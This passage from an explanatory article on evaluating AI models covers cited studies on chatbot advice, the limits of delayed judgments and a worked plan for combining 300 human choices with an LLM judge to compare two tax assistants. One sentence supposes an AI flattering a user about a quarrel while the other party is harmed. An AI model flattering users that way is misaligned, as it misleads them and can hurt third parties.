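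In the remaining cases, a team can still have people judge but change what it asks them or when. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial in which 61.7 per cent of chatbot users said on the same day that they had had a sudden insight, compared with 19.3 per cent of a control group. These immediate judgments largely held a week later, when the figures among those who replied were 55.7 and 22.8 per cent.

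A longer study can also find effects that a single rating would not show. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people for a week as they asked language models for advice. Afterwards, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend or an expert. Users of the standard model and of a model with memory had become less comfortable asking people, but users of a model personalised with their survey answers had not.

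Later judgments are better evidence of some harms than immediate approval is, but they miss others. People forget, and those who stopped using the product may not reply. Someone who came to believe a falsehood has no reason to regret the conversation that convinced them. A user whom the AI flattered about a quarrel may stay satisfied even if the other person was harmed.

### A plan for 300 human judgments

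Suppose a small team runs a tax-advice assistant, A, and is considering a replacement, B. Novices make up 80 per cent of its users and professionals 20 per cent. The team wants to know which assistant people prefer overall and whether the answer is the same in both groups. It writes down in advance what result would lead it to release B, then divides its 300 judgments:

| Purpose | Judgments | From whom |
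|---|---|---|
| Building the LLM judge | 60 | Users in May |
| Main comparison | 200 | 100 novices and 100 professionals in June, one choice each |
| Later check | 40 | 20 from each group, a week after their first choice |

In May, the team adjusts the judge's prompt as much as it likes, then freezes it. In June, it invites randomly chosen users from each group. Each person makes a real request, sees both answers without names and in random order, and picks one. The judge compares the same answers in both orders, along with the answers to 900 other June requests from each group. The team tests accuracy separately, using tax questions with known answers and none of the 300 judgments.

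The results might look like this:

| | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| People who chose B, of 100 | 62% | 44% |
| Judge chose B, same 100 cases | 66% | 60% |
| Judge chose B, 900 other cases | 70% | 58% |
| Corrected share for B | 64% ± 8 | 43% ± 8 |

If the judge's verdicts correlate at 0.55 with people's in each group, the best weight on the judge is about 0.5. The estimate for novices is then 62 + 0.5 × (70 − 66) = 64 per cent, and for professionals 44 + 0.5 × (58 − 60) = 43 per cent. Weighting these estimates by group size gives B 60 per cent of wins overall, with a margin of about 7 points.

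The judge's results alone would have favoured B for everyone. The human choices support B for novices but not for professionals. Professionals may prefer A, though the interval for the share of them choosing B, 35 to 51 per cent, just includes an even split. The team could release B to novices, keep A for professionals and collect more choices from professionals.

To see what the judge contributed, the team can use the earlier formula for the worth of human labels, adjusted for a limited number of judged cases:

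n / (1 − r² · (1 − n/N)).

With n = 100 labels, N = 1,000 cases and r = 0.55, the effective sample is 137 labels per group, so the judge adds the equivalent of 74 choices across both groups. Building the judge used 60 choices, which leaves a net gain of 14 before the cost of running it. If r were 0.45, the judge would add only about 45 choices, and the team would have done better to collect 60 more choices from users for the comparison itself. Arawjo suggests aiming for an r² of at least 0.4, which means a correlation of about 0.63, and abandoning a judge whose r² is below 0.2. A team that has no ready-made judge and needs only one comparison may reasonably skip building one. Building a judge is worthwhile when the same frozen judge is used in several comparisons, each with new human labels.

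For the later check, the team shows 40 of the participants the same two answers again after they have had time to act on the advice. Some will switch because their choices are inconsistent, but those switches should go equally often in each direction. If 10 people switch and 9 of them move from B to A, chance would produce a split that lopsided only about 2 per cent of the time, and the team should find out what the people who switched learned during the week. Forty people are enough to detect a large reversal but too few to detect a small one.

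The main remaining risk is that users who accept the invitation differ from those who decline. Two hundred choices are too few to train the models that the doubly robust method needs, so the team should report how many people declined in each group. It should also publish the judge's version and prompt, the sampling method, the correlation and the uncorrected results. Because the team used these choices to decide on a release, it will need new ones to test the next version.
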